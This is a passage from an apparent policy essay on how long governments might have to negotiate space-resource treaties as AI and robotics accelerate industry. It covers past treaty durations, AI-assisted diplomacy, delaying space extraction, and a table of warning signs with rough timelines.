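| Law of the Sea Convention | 1973 | 9 | 21 |

The quickest talks had the backing of both superpowers and avoided the hardest economic questions. The Outer Space Treaty also built on principles that the United Nations had adopted in 1963. The two slowest negotiations were over how to divide valuable minerals among more than a hundred countries. Detailed rules on space mining could easily take as long, so there would be enough time for them only in the longest windows. A short deal between the United States and China, for example to keep certain sites open and announce large landings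 in advance, might take one to three years.

AI could speed up some of this work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI diplomats could find bargains that human negotiators would miss. They could also examine each side's secrets, report only the agreed deal and then forget everything else. Other AI systems could check whether both sides kept their promises. But the paper warns that superintelligent AI might not dramatically speed up treaty negotiations.

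AI would probably make treaty drafting and verification much faster, but leaders would still have to trust the result and win over their parliaments and generals. A government would also have reason to distrust a treaty drafted by a rival's more capable AI, so AI diplomacy would work best between countries with similar systems. Rushing decisions can also be dangerous. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one his brother's government reached.

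Talks may be easiest before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a country would rather be guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources than have a 20 per cent chance of getting them all, so rivals could gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. Early rules could also last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty has, essentially unchanged for nearly 60 years.

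### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could also try to lengthen the window. The same paper suggests that a leading country could use a secure lead to slow AI development during the most dangerous period, if it credibly promised to share the benefits. Safety tests before the release of new AI systems would also slow progress, but probably only under an international agreement. Developing better algorithms sooner could also help, by leaving less room for a sudden jump later.

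Binder doubts that restraint would last. He argues in his interview with Moorhouse that competition makes low growth unstable. He writes in his article that even if the United States and China both gave up automated industry, they would have to stop every other country from building it. Any country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years.

Delaying space industry looks more practical than delaying robot manufacturing on Earth, because launches are hard to hide, whereas a robot factory looks much like any other factory from outside. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests postponing large-scale extraction of resources off Earth and restricting attempts to seize them.

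A ban on landings would not stop countries from preparing, however. If factories on Earth doubled every year during a five-year ban, the seed a country could send afterwards would be 32 times larger. Industry off Earth would then need five fewer doublings, saving 7.5 years in the middle case, so it could overtake Earth's industry sooner than without the ban. The ban would still give negotiators five more years before first extraction. But it would also make any later race more sudden, so it would be much more useful if the parties agreed on rules before it ended.

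### Signs that the window is narrowing

The thresholds below are judgements, except the one for AI research, which comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The dates are for the middle case.

| Sign | Threshold | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research | Half of the work of machine-learning researchers | Before year 0 |
| Robots multiply | The world's stock doubles in under two years, compared with six for its last doubling | Years 1 to 3 |
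| Electricity supply grows | Over 20 per cent a year in a large economy, two years running | Years 3 to 5 |
| One country pulls ahead | It makes half the world's machinery and stops selling its best robots abroad | Years 4 to 7 |
| Launches multiply | One operator lifts 30,000 tonnes in a year, ten times the world total for 2025, and refuels ships in orbit | Years 4 to 6 |
| Heavy equipment reaches the Moon | One operator lands 100 tonnes of mining machinery | Year 6 |
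| Lunar machines last | A digger and an oxygen plant run for six months without parts from Earth | Years 7 to 8 |
| Factories build themselves | Local material makes up half the mass of new equipment | Years 9 to 10 |
| A space power rejects existing law | It gives notice that it will leave the Outer Space Treaty | Any time |

Some of these signs could mislead. Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a tiny base, so the total stock of robots is a better measure than the growth rate. A government could also hide how many robots it has, but it would struggle to hide a 20 per cent rise in electricity supply or a hundred Starship launches.

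If governments waited for signs on the Moon, they would have too little time for a long negotiation. In the middle case, the first large landing would come about four years before the industry there builds most of its own expansion, which is less than half the time diplomats needed for the Moon Agreement. The robot and electricity thresholds would leave five to nine years, but a government that landed human-built machines early could shorten that by four years.
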